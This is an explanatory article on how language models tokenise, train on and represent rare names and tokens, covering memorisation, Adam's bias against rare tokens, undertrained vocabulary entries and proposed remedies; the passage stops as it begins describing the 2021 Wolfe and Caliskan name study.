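# Word frequency, rare names and memorisation in language models

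## What it means for a model to overfit or memorise a rare name

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It produces new text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities, one small unit at a time. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The models learn from very large collections of writing, in which some people's names appear millions of times and others only a few hundred times.

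In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) concluded that four models overfit rare first names, fitting them too closely to the few contexts in which they had occurred. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) withdrew part of the evidence because a bug had affected the measurement used to distinguish overfitting from underfitting. After the bug was fixed, there was no significant link between that measurement and name frequency.

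What "overfit" could mean for a single name depends on how a model learns from text in the first place.

### Training by prediction

Models process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can handle. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe pretraining, the first stage of training, as repeated prediction in which the text itself supplies the answers. At each position the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The training program then finds the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and turns it into a penalty, the loss:

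loss = −ln p(correct next token)

If the text is "Her name is Mary" and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.02 after "Her name is", the loss at that position is about 3.9. The loss would be about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at a probability of 1. The program averages the loss over many positions, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and moves on to more text. Some older models, such as BERT, learn from a variant of the task in which the program hides a word and the model predicts it from the words on both sides.

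The weights include an input vector for each token in the vocabulary, a list of numbers that the model looks up before it processes the sentence. The input vector for "Jordan" is the same in "Jordan passed the ball" as in "Jordan borders Iraq". The model's layers then combine it with information from the surrounding tokens to produce a contextual representation, a new vector that differs between the two sentences. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, training adjusts the input vectors along with all the other weights, so they come to hold numbers that help with prediction.

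Researchers often measure how well a model predicts text outside its training data using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. This matters for names because one model may treat a name as a single token while another splits it into three.

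### Why most words are rare

Word counts in ordinary writing are extremely unequal. Under Zipf's law, a word's count is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times. The law therefore predicts about 35,000 occurrences for the second word and 23,300 for the third. The real counts are 36,411 for "of" and 28,852 for "and". The law also predicts about 70 occurrences for the word at rank 1,000 and 7 for the word at rank 10,000.

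Zipf's law is an approximation. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 books, and one version fitted over 40% of them across the whole range of frequencies. Departures from the law among rare words widen the gap between common and rare words. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* (Tria and colleagues, 2018) describes a second, steeper slope there, with an exponent above two, so doubling the rank cuts the count to less than a quarter rather than to half.

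New words also keep appearing as a text gets longer. Shakespeare's works contain about 31,000 distinct words in 884,000 words of running text, and a modern corpus of 440 million words contains about 2 million distinct words (figures collected by Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). As a rule of thumb, the number of distinct words grows a little faster than the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long has somewhat more than twice as many. Names and technical terms add to this growth indefinitely, while grammatical words such as "of" soon stop doing so.

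This inequality directly affects the loss. Suppose a training text contains "the" a million times and a certain name a hundred times. Reducing the loss by 0.01 at every "the" lowers the total by 10,000. Reducing the loss at every occurrence of the name from 10 to zero, the most any model could do, lowers the total by only 1,000. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this imbalance as one of the main reasons models retain rare facts poorly. A model can still learn from the hundred occurrences, but they have little weight in the average.

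### How a tokeniser splits a name

A fixed list of whole words can't include every name if new names keep appearing. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this problem in translation systems, whose vocabularies typically held 30,000 to 50,000 words. Of the 100 rare words they examined from their German training text, all outside the 50,000 most frequent, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. They represented rare words as sequences of smaller units, which they obtained by adapting byte pair encoding, a data compression method. Many language models use this method or a related one.

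The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in the text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats the count. Here is an invented text with only three distinct words: "mary" ten times, "am" six times and "maryam" once. (The original method also marks the end of each word, which this example leaves out.)

| Merge | Pair and its count | "mary" | "am" | "maryam" |
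|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | m a r y | a m | m a r y a m |
| 1 | m + a, 11 | ma r y | a m | ma r y a m |
| 2 | ma + r, 11 | mar y | a m | mar y a m |
| 3 | mar + y, 11 | mary | a m | mary a m |
| 4 | a + m, 7 | mary | am | mary am |

At the start, three pairs tie with a count of 11, and the example merges the leftmost first. After four merges, the common name is a single token, or "singly tokenised", and the rare name, Maryam, is two tokens, "mary" and "am". The designer chooses the number of merges. A fifth would join "mary" and "am", which occur together once, and give Maryam its own entry in the vocabulary.

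A rare name can therefore be made of common tokens. Maryam occurs once in this text, but its tokens are the most common ones in it: "mary" occurs 11 times and "am" 7 times. Its input vectors are so well trained, although much of that training came from other words. The "am" in Maryam has the same input vector as the "am" in "I am tired". Only the combination of tokens is rare, and a model has to represent that combination in its later layers.

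A token can also be in the vocabulary but absent from the tokenised text. "Mar" was added at the second merge and lost all its occurrences at the third, so a model can't learn a vector for it from that text. Sennrich and colleagues found a real instance in their vocabulary, "safeguar", which had always been merged into "safeguard". The token no longer occurred, even though "safeguard" isn't a rare word. The same problem can affect a name. Amy doesn't appear in the invented text, and the learned merges split it into "am" and "y", but "y" has no occurrences of its own after the merges. A rare name can therefore consist of common tokens, as Maryam does, or contain a token that has had almost no training, as Amy does here. In real text the letter "y" does occur by itself, so Amy would not have this problem.

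Findings about rare tokens do not automatically apply to rare names. Evidence that models have poor vectors for rare vocabulary entries applies to a token like "safeguar", and perhaps to a rare name that has its own entry. Whether it also applies to the name Maryam depends on the tokeniser.

Tokenisers can split the same name differently. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, note that "Nancy" is one token for BERT, while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". Even within one model, the split can change with the name's position. According to lecture notes from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, the same letters with and without a leading space are separate vocabulary entries, so a name may be whole in the middle of a sentence but split at the beginning.

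An and Rudinger also stress that the number of tokens in a name correlates strongly with its frequency. Anyone who compares common names with rare ones is therefore usually also comparing single-token names with names split into several tokens, and has to separate the effects of frequency and tokenisation before attributing a result to either.

### Overfitting, underfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. It underfits when it learns too little from its training examples and performs poorly on both those and new ones. A model has memorised something when it can reproduce that specific thing from its training data, and a model that does this can still perform well on everything else.

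Suppose "Maryam" occurs in three training sentences, all about the same swimming coach. A model that overfits the name will predict words about swimming after the name in any context. Its loss is low on the three sentences and high on a new one about a judge called Maryam. A model that underfits the name makes much the same predictions after "Maryam" as after any unfamiliar string of letters, and its loss is high on all four sentences. A model can also memorise a sentence without overfitting the name. It can complete one of the coaching sentences word for word from its opening, but still predict the sentence about the judge as well as it would have without training on the coaching sentences.

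Experiments show that a model can memorise training text while still getting better at predicting new text. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights on repeated passes through about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They took overfitting to begin at the first pass after which perplexity on separate validation text rose. Larger models had generally memorised a greater share of the training text before that point.

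Tirumala and colleagues used a generous test for memorisation, however. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first given the preceding context, which they acknowledge is the same as accuracy. A model that predicts "York" after "New" passes, whether or not it recalls the passage in question. The result is good evidence that close fitting need not harm prediction in general, but weaker evidence about recall of particular passages.

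A model could overfit many rare names while its perplexity on validation text was still falling, because perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens, and common tokens dominate that average. In a validation text of a million tokens, a rare name might account for 20. If the loss at each of those 20 positions rose by 5, which would be a severe failure, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001. To detect this kind of overfitting, a researcher would have to measure the loss on new sentences that contain the names.

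Memorising rare examples can even help a model. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, review theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman, who argued that when data contain many rare but valid cases, a model has to memorise some of them to do well on new data, because the new data will contain similar cases. The survey also describes "benign overfitting", in which a model fits its training data almost perfectly, errors included, and still predicts new data well. Under the definition used here, that isn't overfitting, because performance on new data hasn't suffered. Other networks reach perfect accuracy on their training data but do no better than chance on anything else. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for grouping unusual but valid examples with plain errors. A frequency count alone would not distinguish a rare name,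 which is valid, from a misspelling of a common one, which is an error.

### Four questions about the same name

Researchers use "memorise" for several things that can come apart, and a good deal of confusion about rare names comes from running them together.

Training may set a token's vectors poorly if the token rarely occurs, counting its occurrences across all words. This is a problem with the vocabulary and can arise without involving any particular passage or person. Sennrich and colleagues avoided some of these cases by leaving infrequent units out of their network's vocabulary.

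Researchers study how much a model's contextual representation of a name changes when the sentence around it changes. If the vector for "Maryam" stayed nearly the same in a sentence about a court and a sentence about a swimming pool, the model would be making little use of the context. The 2021 claim about overfitting and first names is based on how these vectors behave, not on measurements of loss on new sentences. But a vector that barely changes could come from either overfitting, where the model ties the name to its few old contexts, or underfitting, where the model has learned too little about the name for the context to affect the vector.

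A model may be able to reproduce a training passage that contains a rare name. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorisation, uses the usual test, which is to give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest exactly. If it does, the model has memorised the passage verbatim. The natural count here is the number of times the whole passage occurs, its repetition count, which can be high even if every name in the passage is obscure. A software licence copied into thousands of files may contain the name of a programmer who appears nowhere else. Models can also memorise rare passages. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied both the "recitation" of duplicated sequences and the "recollection" of rare ones in Pythia, a family of openly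 available models. They found that other training data work against recitation and cause forgetting, which explains why duplicated sequences need more copies.

A model that can supply facts about a person may show what *FictionalQA* treats as factual memorisation, in which the content of an answer matches a training document but the wording differs. *FictionalQA* tests for this by asking about facts that the model encountered only inside documents, and reports that models very often learn facts without memorising verbatim any document that contains them. Conversely, a model might recite the licence with the programmer's name in its proper place but be unable to say who the programmer was. For rare people, the training objective can also reward a plausible generality over the truth. Badhe and colleagues give the example of someone born in eighteenth-century France, for whom a model may do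 better on average by predicting "peasant" than by predicting a specific individual. The relevant count is how often the training text connects a fact with that particular person. The frequency of the first name is a poor guide to this count, since "Maryam" may occur thousands of times in a collection that mentions a particular Maryam twice.

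## How training updates the vectors of rare tokens

Each token in a model's vocabulary has its own weights in two vectors. The input vector represents the token when it appears in the text the model is processing. The output vector, in the output layer, helps set the token's probability of coming next. Tokens share almost all the other weights, so a shortage of examples affects a rare token most directly in these two vectors.

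Some models use a single vector for each token in both the input and output layers (weight tying). Among the open models examined in *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), GPT-2 and Google's Gemma tie the two, while Pythia, OLMo and Llama 3 keep them separate. Tying matters because the input and output layers update a token's vector under different conditions.

### Input vectors and the number of updates

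At each step, the training program takes a batch of text and adjusts the weights using the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. If a model has separate input and output vectors, the input vector of a token that is absent from the batch has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero.

Suppose that each position in a batch of n tokens holds a given token with probability f, independently of the other positions. The batch then contains the token at least once with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, and over a whole training run

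expected updates = steps × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a run of 200 billion tokens in batches of 16,384, or about 12.2 million steps. Its rarest tokens occur once in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 120 million tokens, so f is about 8.3 × 10⁻⁹. A batch has roughly a 0.014% chance of containing such a token, so the token's input vector gets about 1,660 updates during the run, or one every 7,350 steps.

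For the most common tokens, with f at 8.3 × 10⁻³, Jaiswal and colleagues give 1.66 billion updates, which is impossible because a run of 12.2 million steps can update a vector at most 12.2 million times. Their figure comes from an approximation, steps × f × n, which counts a token's occurrences instead of the batches that contain it. The two counts agree for a rare token, but a token with this frequency occurs about 136 times per batch. Its vector is updated at practically every step, so it gets about 7,400 times as many updates as the rare one, rather than the million times as many that the approximation gives.

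The same approximation affects their estimate of the total gradient signal. They conclude that a rare token accumulates at most 0.001% of the signal of a common one. With their other assumptions unchanged, the exact formula gives a limit of about 0.14%.

The number of updates also depends heavily on the batch size. With 4.1 million tokens per batch, the same 200 billion tokens would take only about 49,000 steps. The common token could then get at most 49,000 updates, while the rare one would still get about 1,630. The ratio between them would shrink to about 30, even though the training text was the same. How often a token occurs in the text is therefore a better guide to how much a model can learn about it.

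Even 1,660 is only a rough figure for any real token, because the frequencies come from Wikipedia, but Jaiswal and colleagues trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. The formula also leaves out the clustering of names. If a surname occurs 20 times in one article, all 20 occurrences may fall in a single batch and produce only one update.

Rare tokens make up much of the vocabulary. Only about half of the 128,256 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary occur in WikiText-103, and three tenths of those occur 20 times or fewer. These rare tokens include "Teotihuacan" and lowercase "morgan", so even a familiar name can have a spelling that is a rare token.

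### The output layer and word frequency

At each position, the model's layers produce a final internal vector, h. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's output vector and h, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) describes how the gradient moves the output vectors. The correct next token's vector moves towards h in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Every other token's vector moves away from h in proportion to its own probability.

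The output layer updates every token's vector at every step, even if the token is absent from the batch. Suppose a token makes up one in a million tokens of the text, and the model always gives it a probability of one in a million. Over a million positions, it gets 999,999 tiny pushes down, which add up to about 1, and a single push up of about 1, so they balance. If the model gave it a higher probability, the pushes down would outweigh the push up and the probability would fall. If the probability were too low, it would rise. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, a token's average probability therefore tends towards its true frequency.

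Models learn these overall frequencies early in training. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, found that after a few hundred updates a translation model gives each token a probability roughly equal to its overall frequency, whatever the context. They then supplied the frequencies before training by setting each token's bias, a number that many output layers add to the token's score, to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Translation quality was as good or better on five of six datasets, and it rose earlier in training on five.

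When Meister and colleagues instead started the biases at zero, as is usual, the biases hardly moved during training. The model must then store word frequency somewhere else. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that BERT and GPT-2 store some of this information in a learned vector, which the model adds just before computing the scores. Without this vector, rare words became more probable and common words less probable. In the smallest GPT-2, the divergence between the model's average predictions and real word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions it rose only to 0.17, so larger models must encode frequency mostly elsewhere.

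Kobayashi and colleagues also generated text with a weaker version of this vector. Weakening it too far produced more proper nouns, along with repetition and ungrammatical sentences. With the vector at 60% strength, the smallest GPT-2's score for resemblance to human writing fell from 0.85 to 0.18. With the vector at half strength, the second-largest GPT-2 produced more varied text and its score barely changed (0.91, against 0.90 at full strength). Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that larger models predict rare words from context about as well as common ones, so making rare words more probable does less harm.

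These experiments show that a rare name's low probability can come partly from a general adjustment for frequency. The model applies this adjustment to all rare words in every context, even if it has learned nothing else about the name.

### How Adam can underestimate rare tokens

Most language models train with Adam or a close relative of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent squared gradients and divides each update by the square root of that average. A weight whose gradients are usually small therefore gets larger updates than it would under SGD. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the running average for a token's vector is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, so for the same gradient, the vector of a token 10,000 times rarer than another gets an update about 100 times larger.

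Adam partly compensates for rare tokens having few examples. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that rare tokens get too little gradient, but they add up raw gradients, as if the models were trained with SGD. They used Adam, so their argument overstates the disadvantage.

However, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses a side effect of the same division in the output layer. When a rare token appears, its large gradient immediately raises the running average, so Adam divides the upward push by a large number. The average then decays while the token is absent, so Adam divides the small downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. As a result, when the token's predicted probability matches its true frequency, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones, and the probability falls until the two balance again at a lower level.

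How far it falls depends on how long the token is absent compared with how long the running average lasts. Adam's setting β₂ controls the second of these: the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 20 steps at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. If q is the token's true frequency and B the number of tokens in a batch, a rare token appears about once every 1/(qB) steps. Kar combines the two in one number:

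κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, training settles at

probability / true frequency = κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

At a κ of 1 the ratio is 0.771, so the model predicts the token at about 77% of its true frequency. The ratio falls to 0.224 at a κ of 5 and 0.034 at a κ of 10. With β₂ at 0.95, a κ of 10 corresponds to a token that appears once every 200 steps. Longer training and a lower learning rate don't remove the error, because it is present at the point where training converges. SGD doesn't have this error.

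Real tokens appear at irregular intervals, so Kar simulated random appearances. The formula still worked reasonably well for κ below 1, where the error was small and sometimes slightly positive. For larger κ, it understated the shortfall. In a simulation with 5,000 tokens, those with κ near 5 ended up at about 3% of their true frequency, while the formula predicts 22%. Occasional very long absences cause most of the shortfall.

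Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text with known probabilities. For tokens that appeared in fewer than about one batch in 20, the model trained using Adam with β₂ at 0.95 typically assigned a probability of about 7% of the token's frequency in the training data. The figure was 94% with β₂ at 0.999 and 80% with SGD. SGD does not have this error, so its shortfall reflects unfinished training and indicates how precise the measurement is. The models with the error also matched the true probabilities less closely overall, but Kar did not work out how much of that came from rare tokens.

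Batch size determines which tokens this affects. The ratio κ exceeds 1 when a token's frequency is below (1 − β₂)/B. With β₂ at 0.95 and 4,096 tokens per batch, the threshold is about one occurrence in 82,000 tokens, and a large part of the vocabulary is rarer than that. With about 4.1 million tokens per batch, the threshold falls to one in 82 million. Kar concludes that pretraining with batches this large affects only extremely rare tokens, but that fine-tuning with small batches could affect many more.

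Rare names may well be that rare. A name that is a single token and occurs 300 times in 200 billion tokens has a κ of about 8, even with batches of 4.1 million tokens. Under the formula, its average probability would be about 7% of its true frequency. Nobody has measured this in a large language model. The calculation also omits the small constant that Adam adds to the number it divides by. This constant weakens the effect once gradients become small enough.

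In the run that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, with β₂ at 0.95 and 16,384 tokens per batch, the threshold would be about one occurrence per 330,000 tokens. More than 60% of the tokens they studied are rarer than that in WikiText-103. Adam could therefore cause some of the poor performance on rare tokens that they attribute to too little gradient.

### Conflicting findings on vector length

Some researchers find that rare tokens have short vectors, and others find that they have long ones. Short vectors might be expected if rare tokens get little training, because their vectors would stay close to the small random values at which they start.

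*FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018) studied word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and found that the vectors of common words moved about twice as far during training as those of rare words, which stayed near the origin. Jaiswal and colleagues likewise found shorter vectors for rarer tokens in a Llama-type model with a billion weights, and the rare tokens' vectors kept shrinking during training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, by contrast, found that rare tokens had longer vectors under standard Adam. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that agree with Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk.

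| Source | Vectors | Training method | Rare tokens' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | word2vec | SGD | Shorter |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Input vectors of a Llama-type model | Adam, weight decay 0.1 | Shorter, and shrinking |
| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk | Tied vectors of GPT-2-type models | Adam, no weight decay on vectors | Longer |
| Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk | Tied vectors of GPT-2-type models | Coupled Adam, no weight decay on vectors | Shorter |

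Weight tying can be at most part of the explanation. The output layer updates a tied vector at every step, so the vector keeps moving even when its token is absent. But the last two rows of the table both describe tied vectors, from models with the same design and training data. They differ only in that one row's models were trained with Coupled Adam, a variant of Adam that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose, which divides every token's update by a shared average instead of the token's own. The correlation between vector length and frequency was between −0.47 and −0.66 with standard Adam and between +0.77 and +0.87 with Coupled Adam.

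A rare token's vector can become long without the model having learned much about that token, probably because all the vectors share a drift and rare tokens get few upward pushes to counteract it. Under SGD, the upward and downward pushes in the output layer cancel across the vocabulary, so the average vector stays where it started. Adam magnifies the small pushes on rare tokens, so the pushes no longer cancel. The average vector grew to between 63% and 82% of the length of a typical vector under Adam, but never exceeded 3% under Coupled Adam.

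However, the correlations use raw frequencies rather than logarithms, so the few most common tokens strongly influence them. A negative correlation could result largely from "the" and a few other tokens having short vectors, so it is weaker evidence of differences between moderately rare and very rare tokens.

Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can shorten the vectors of rare tokens. Land and Bartolo point out that an untied input vector gets no gradient while its token is absent, so weight decay pulls it towards zero. In the run that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, at the highest learning rate and with weight decay in its usual form, a vector would lose about 7% of its length in a typical gap of 7,350 steps between appearances of its token, which fits the shrinking they observed. But rare tokens' vectors were also shorter under Coupled Adam without weight decay,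 so weight decay isn't necessary for the effect.

The results also depend on what is measured. Bernas and colleagues saved copies of each model's input vectors during training, leaving out the early phase, and measured how far each token's vector typically lay from its own average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the vectors of rarer tokens varied more, with a correlation of about −0.5 between this distance and the logarithm of frequency. In two versions of EuroBERT, the correlations were −0.2 and +0.1. The Pythia result is compatible with the word2vec one because a common word's vector can travel a long way early on and then settle, while a rare word's vector moves less overall but is still changing late in training.

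The best supported explanation for the conflict is therefore a combination of tying and the optimiser, with weight decay adding to the shrinkage of untied vectors. No study has varied all three in the same model, so the length of a rare token's vector is not yet enough to show whether the model has overfitted or underfitted that token.

### Vocabulary entries with almost no training

The extreme case is a token that is in the vocabulary but almost never occurs in training. This can happen because developers often build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space) in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such tokens can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text.

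Land and Bartolo find likely undertrained tokens from the weights alone. In models with untied input and output vectors, they look for unusually short input vectors. In tied models, the output layer pushes the vectors of all unused tokens the same way, so they look for vectors that point in the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that should make the model repeat a token, and confirm the token as undertrained if its probability stays below 1%.

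Land and Bartolo compared measures computed from OLMo's token vectors with how often each token occurs in the model's public training data. The measures tracked the counts across the whole range, from tokens that never occur to extremely common ones. This suggests that undertraining is a matter of degree and doesn't only affect a few broken entries. But when they checked nearly all of OLMo's vocabulary, only 191 of 49,575 tokens failed the repetition test, so most rare tokens get enough training for a model to repeat them.

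In the models Land and Bartolo tested, the tokens they confirmed as undertrained typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The problem is worse when the tokeniser and the model are trained on different text. Pythia and OLMo use the same tokeniser, which its developers built from Pythia's training data. Land and Bartolo confirmed 14 undertrained tokens in Pythia and 178 in OLMo.

Several of the confirmed tokens in GPT-2 are usernames or parts of them, such as " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome". The second is left over from the longer entry " TheNitromeFan", just as "safeguar" was left over from "safeguard". These names were common enough in the tokeniser's text to get their own entries but hardly appeared in training. Having a single token was a disadvantage for them, because a name split into familiar pieces would have had well-trained vectors.

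Unused tokens can also become hard to tell apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that under SGD with weight decay, two output vectors whose tokens never occur move closer together. At each step, the distance between them is at most the old distance multiplied by

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ the strength of the weight decay, r the maximum length of h, and p the highest probability the model gives either token. As training drives p towards zero, the last term disappears and the distance shrinks. The proof doesn't cover Adam, but a collapse also occurred in experiments with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It happened even with the weight decay set to zero, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

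The same thing happens in Gemma 3, a large released model with 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues compared the tied vectors of these tokens using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the smallest version, with a billion weights, the average similarity was 0.78 among unused tokens and 0.09 among a sample of used ones. In the largest version, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01.

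They then fine-tuned the smallest version on logic puzzles that used different sets of tokens as variable names. With English adjectives or letters, the model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps. With the unused tokens, it took about 5,000 steps, so the damage was reversible with more training.

The evidence for tokens that are merely rare is much weaker. Lazić and colleagues compared Gemma 3 before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. They found that the vectors of some tokens for web-page code and non-Latin scripts had become more similar. The cosine similarity of one pair rose from −0.04 to 0.27. They think it plausible that these tokens were rare in the instruction data, which are not public, and suspect the change did little harm.

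### When models learn rare tokens

The vectors of a rare token can also be poor because training has not yet improved them. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and repeatedly measured its loss at individual positions in separate validation text. The loss at a position usually stayed high for a while, dropped over a fairly short period, and then levelled off. They call the middle of that drop the learning time.

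The model learned rare tokens substantially later than frequent ones. Rarity may not be the only reason, because the model also learned tokens later when it could predict them only from a long stretch of context, and Wang and colleagues did not separate the two effects. The model could learn a rare surname late for both reasons if the surname depends on a first name several paragraphs earlier.

Since this was validation text, a late drop in loss means the model was still getting better at predicting the token in new sentences. If the model had mainly been overfitting rare tokens, the loss at those positions should have risen late in training. It may have risen at some positions, since the method allows for this and averages can hide it, but the general trend was towards later learning.

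### Remedies and their measured gains

Jaiswal and colleagues propose TIDE, a design that gives each token several extra vectors and makes them available at every layer. An ordinary model supplies a token's input vector only once, before the first layer. TIDE stores the extra vectors in separate tables, each with one vector for every token, and each layer sets how much of each vector to use, which can be none. A rare token still gets updates only when it occurs, but each occurrence now trains several vectors.

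The extra vectors also help the model distinguish tokens that appear in similar contexts, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". Two such tokens can have nearly identical internal vectors through most of a model's layers. If these vectors are a distance δ apart and a layer can magnify differences by at most a factor L, its outputs for them can't be more than Lδ apart. If the right outputs are further apart than that, the layer must get at least one of them wrong. A separate vector for each token avoids this limit.

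With eight extra tables in a model with a billion weights, the loss on the rarest tenth of tokens in validation text fell by 0.704, which means the typical probability of the correct token roughly doubled. The loss on the most common tenth fell by only 0.068. With 24 tables, the average score on eight standard tests rose from 61.4 to 63.7.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from better training of rare tokens, because the extra tables also make the model much larger. Eight tables hold about 2.1 billion numbers and 24 hold about 6.3 billion, several times the size of the original model. Each prediction leaves most of these numbers unused, so the model runs only slightly slower, but it has far more room to store information about individual tokens. Comparing TIDE with an equally large model of another design would help separate the effect of better training from the effect of size.

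Coupled Adam needs almost no extra computation by comparison, since it only replaces each token's own average with a shared one. In the small language model that Kar trained, it raised the typical probability of rare tokens from about 7% to 84% of their frequency, close to the result for SGD. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested it on models with up to 2.6 billion weights. In their experiments on smaller models, with 125 million to 760 million weights, it lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.06 with 20 billion tokens of training text. With 5 billion tokens the benefit was less consistent, and the largest of these models did very slightly worse.

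The vectors improved far more. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared the similarity of word vectors with human judgements of how similar the words are. With 20 billion training tokens, the correlation rose from 0.05 or less to 0.57 or more. One of the four sets of word pairs consists of rare words, but the published figure is an average over all four. Coupled Adam takes away the larger steps that Adam gives rare tokens, so larger steps are evidently not enough to produce good vectors.

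Gong and colleagues found that word vectors reveal frequency. In the models they studied, more than 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, and they were often unrelated in meaning. In one model, the neighbours of "Peking" included "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" was far away. Their method, FRAGE, trains a second, small network to distinguish rare words from common ones by their vectors, and trains the main model to make that task harder. This pushes the vectors of rare and common words into the same region.

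On pairs of rare words, agreement with human judgements rose from 52.67 to 58.12, where 100 is perfect, compared with gains of about 3 points on two other sets. The perplexity of a language model on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, fell from 65.8 to 63.4. English-to-German translation quality, measured by the standard BLEU score, rose from 27.30 to 28.36. These models are old and much smaller than current ones, so current models may not show gains of the same size.

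Gong and colleagues also tried giving rare words more weight in the loss, in proportion to how rare they were. Translation quality fell from 27.30 to 26.04, so giving the same few examples more weight is evidently no substitute for having more of them. Weight decay on the word vectors lowered quality from 27.30 to 26.76.

### Undertraining or overfitting

Most of this evidence suggests that rare tokens with their own vocabulary entry are undertrained. The clearest cases are the entries that a model can't repeat. The error that Kar describes also fits the definition of underfitting, because the model's probabilities are too low even on the training text. In Jaiswal and colleagues' experiments, predictions in new text improved more for rare tokens than for common ones, although billions of extra numbers for individual tokens gave the model ample room to overfit the rare ones.

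A rare token's vector can be overfitted as well as undertrained. If it gets only a few updates, each enlarged by Adam, it may depend heavily on the sentences that happened to contain the token. In Pythia, the vectors of rare tokens continued to move, which is consistent with overfitting. Giving rare words more weight failed, which is also consistent with it, although the extra weight could also have made the model worse at common words. None of these studies compares the loss for the same rare tokens in training sentences and in new ones, which would be needed to settle the question.

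A rare token's vector can also be reasonable. In the ordinary input table of one TIDE model, the nearest neighbours of the rare lowercase token "fred" included "Fred", "Larry", "Roger" and "Doug", so the model had learned at least that it was a first name.

These problems need not affect a rare name made of common tokens, such as "Maryam". If a model handles such a name badly, the more likely cause is how its later layers combine the tokens with each other and with the rest of the sentence.

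## How rare first names are represented in context: the 2021 study and its correction

Wolfe and Caliskan followed first names through each of these stages, from the tokeniser to the later layers. They wanted to know whether the names of women and racial minorities are rarer in training text, and whether models represent those names worse as a result. They studied 12-layer versions of four models: BERT, GPT-2, T5 (a Google model that turns one text into another) and XLNet (which was trained to predict words in varying orders). For T5, they studied only the layers that process the input.

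### The names and how often they occur

The names come from a list based on US mortgage applications, which records applicants' self-identified race. Wolfe and Caliskan matched it with US birth records for 1990. They gave each name the race its bearers most often chose and the gender with more births. This left 3,757 names, of which they classed 2,837 as white and only 69 as Black.

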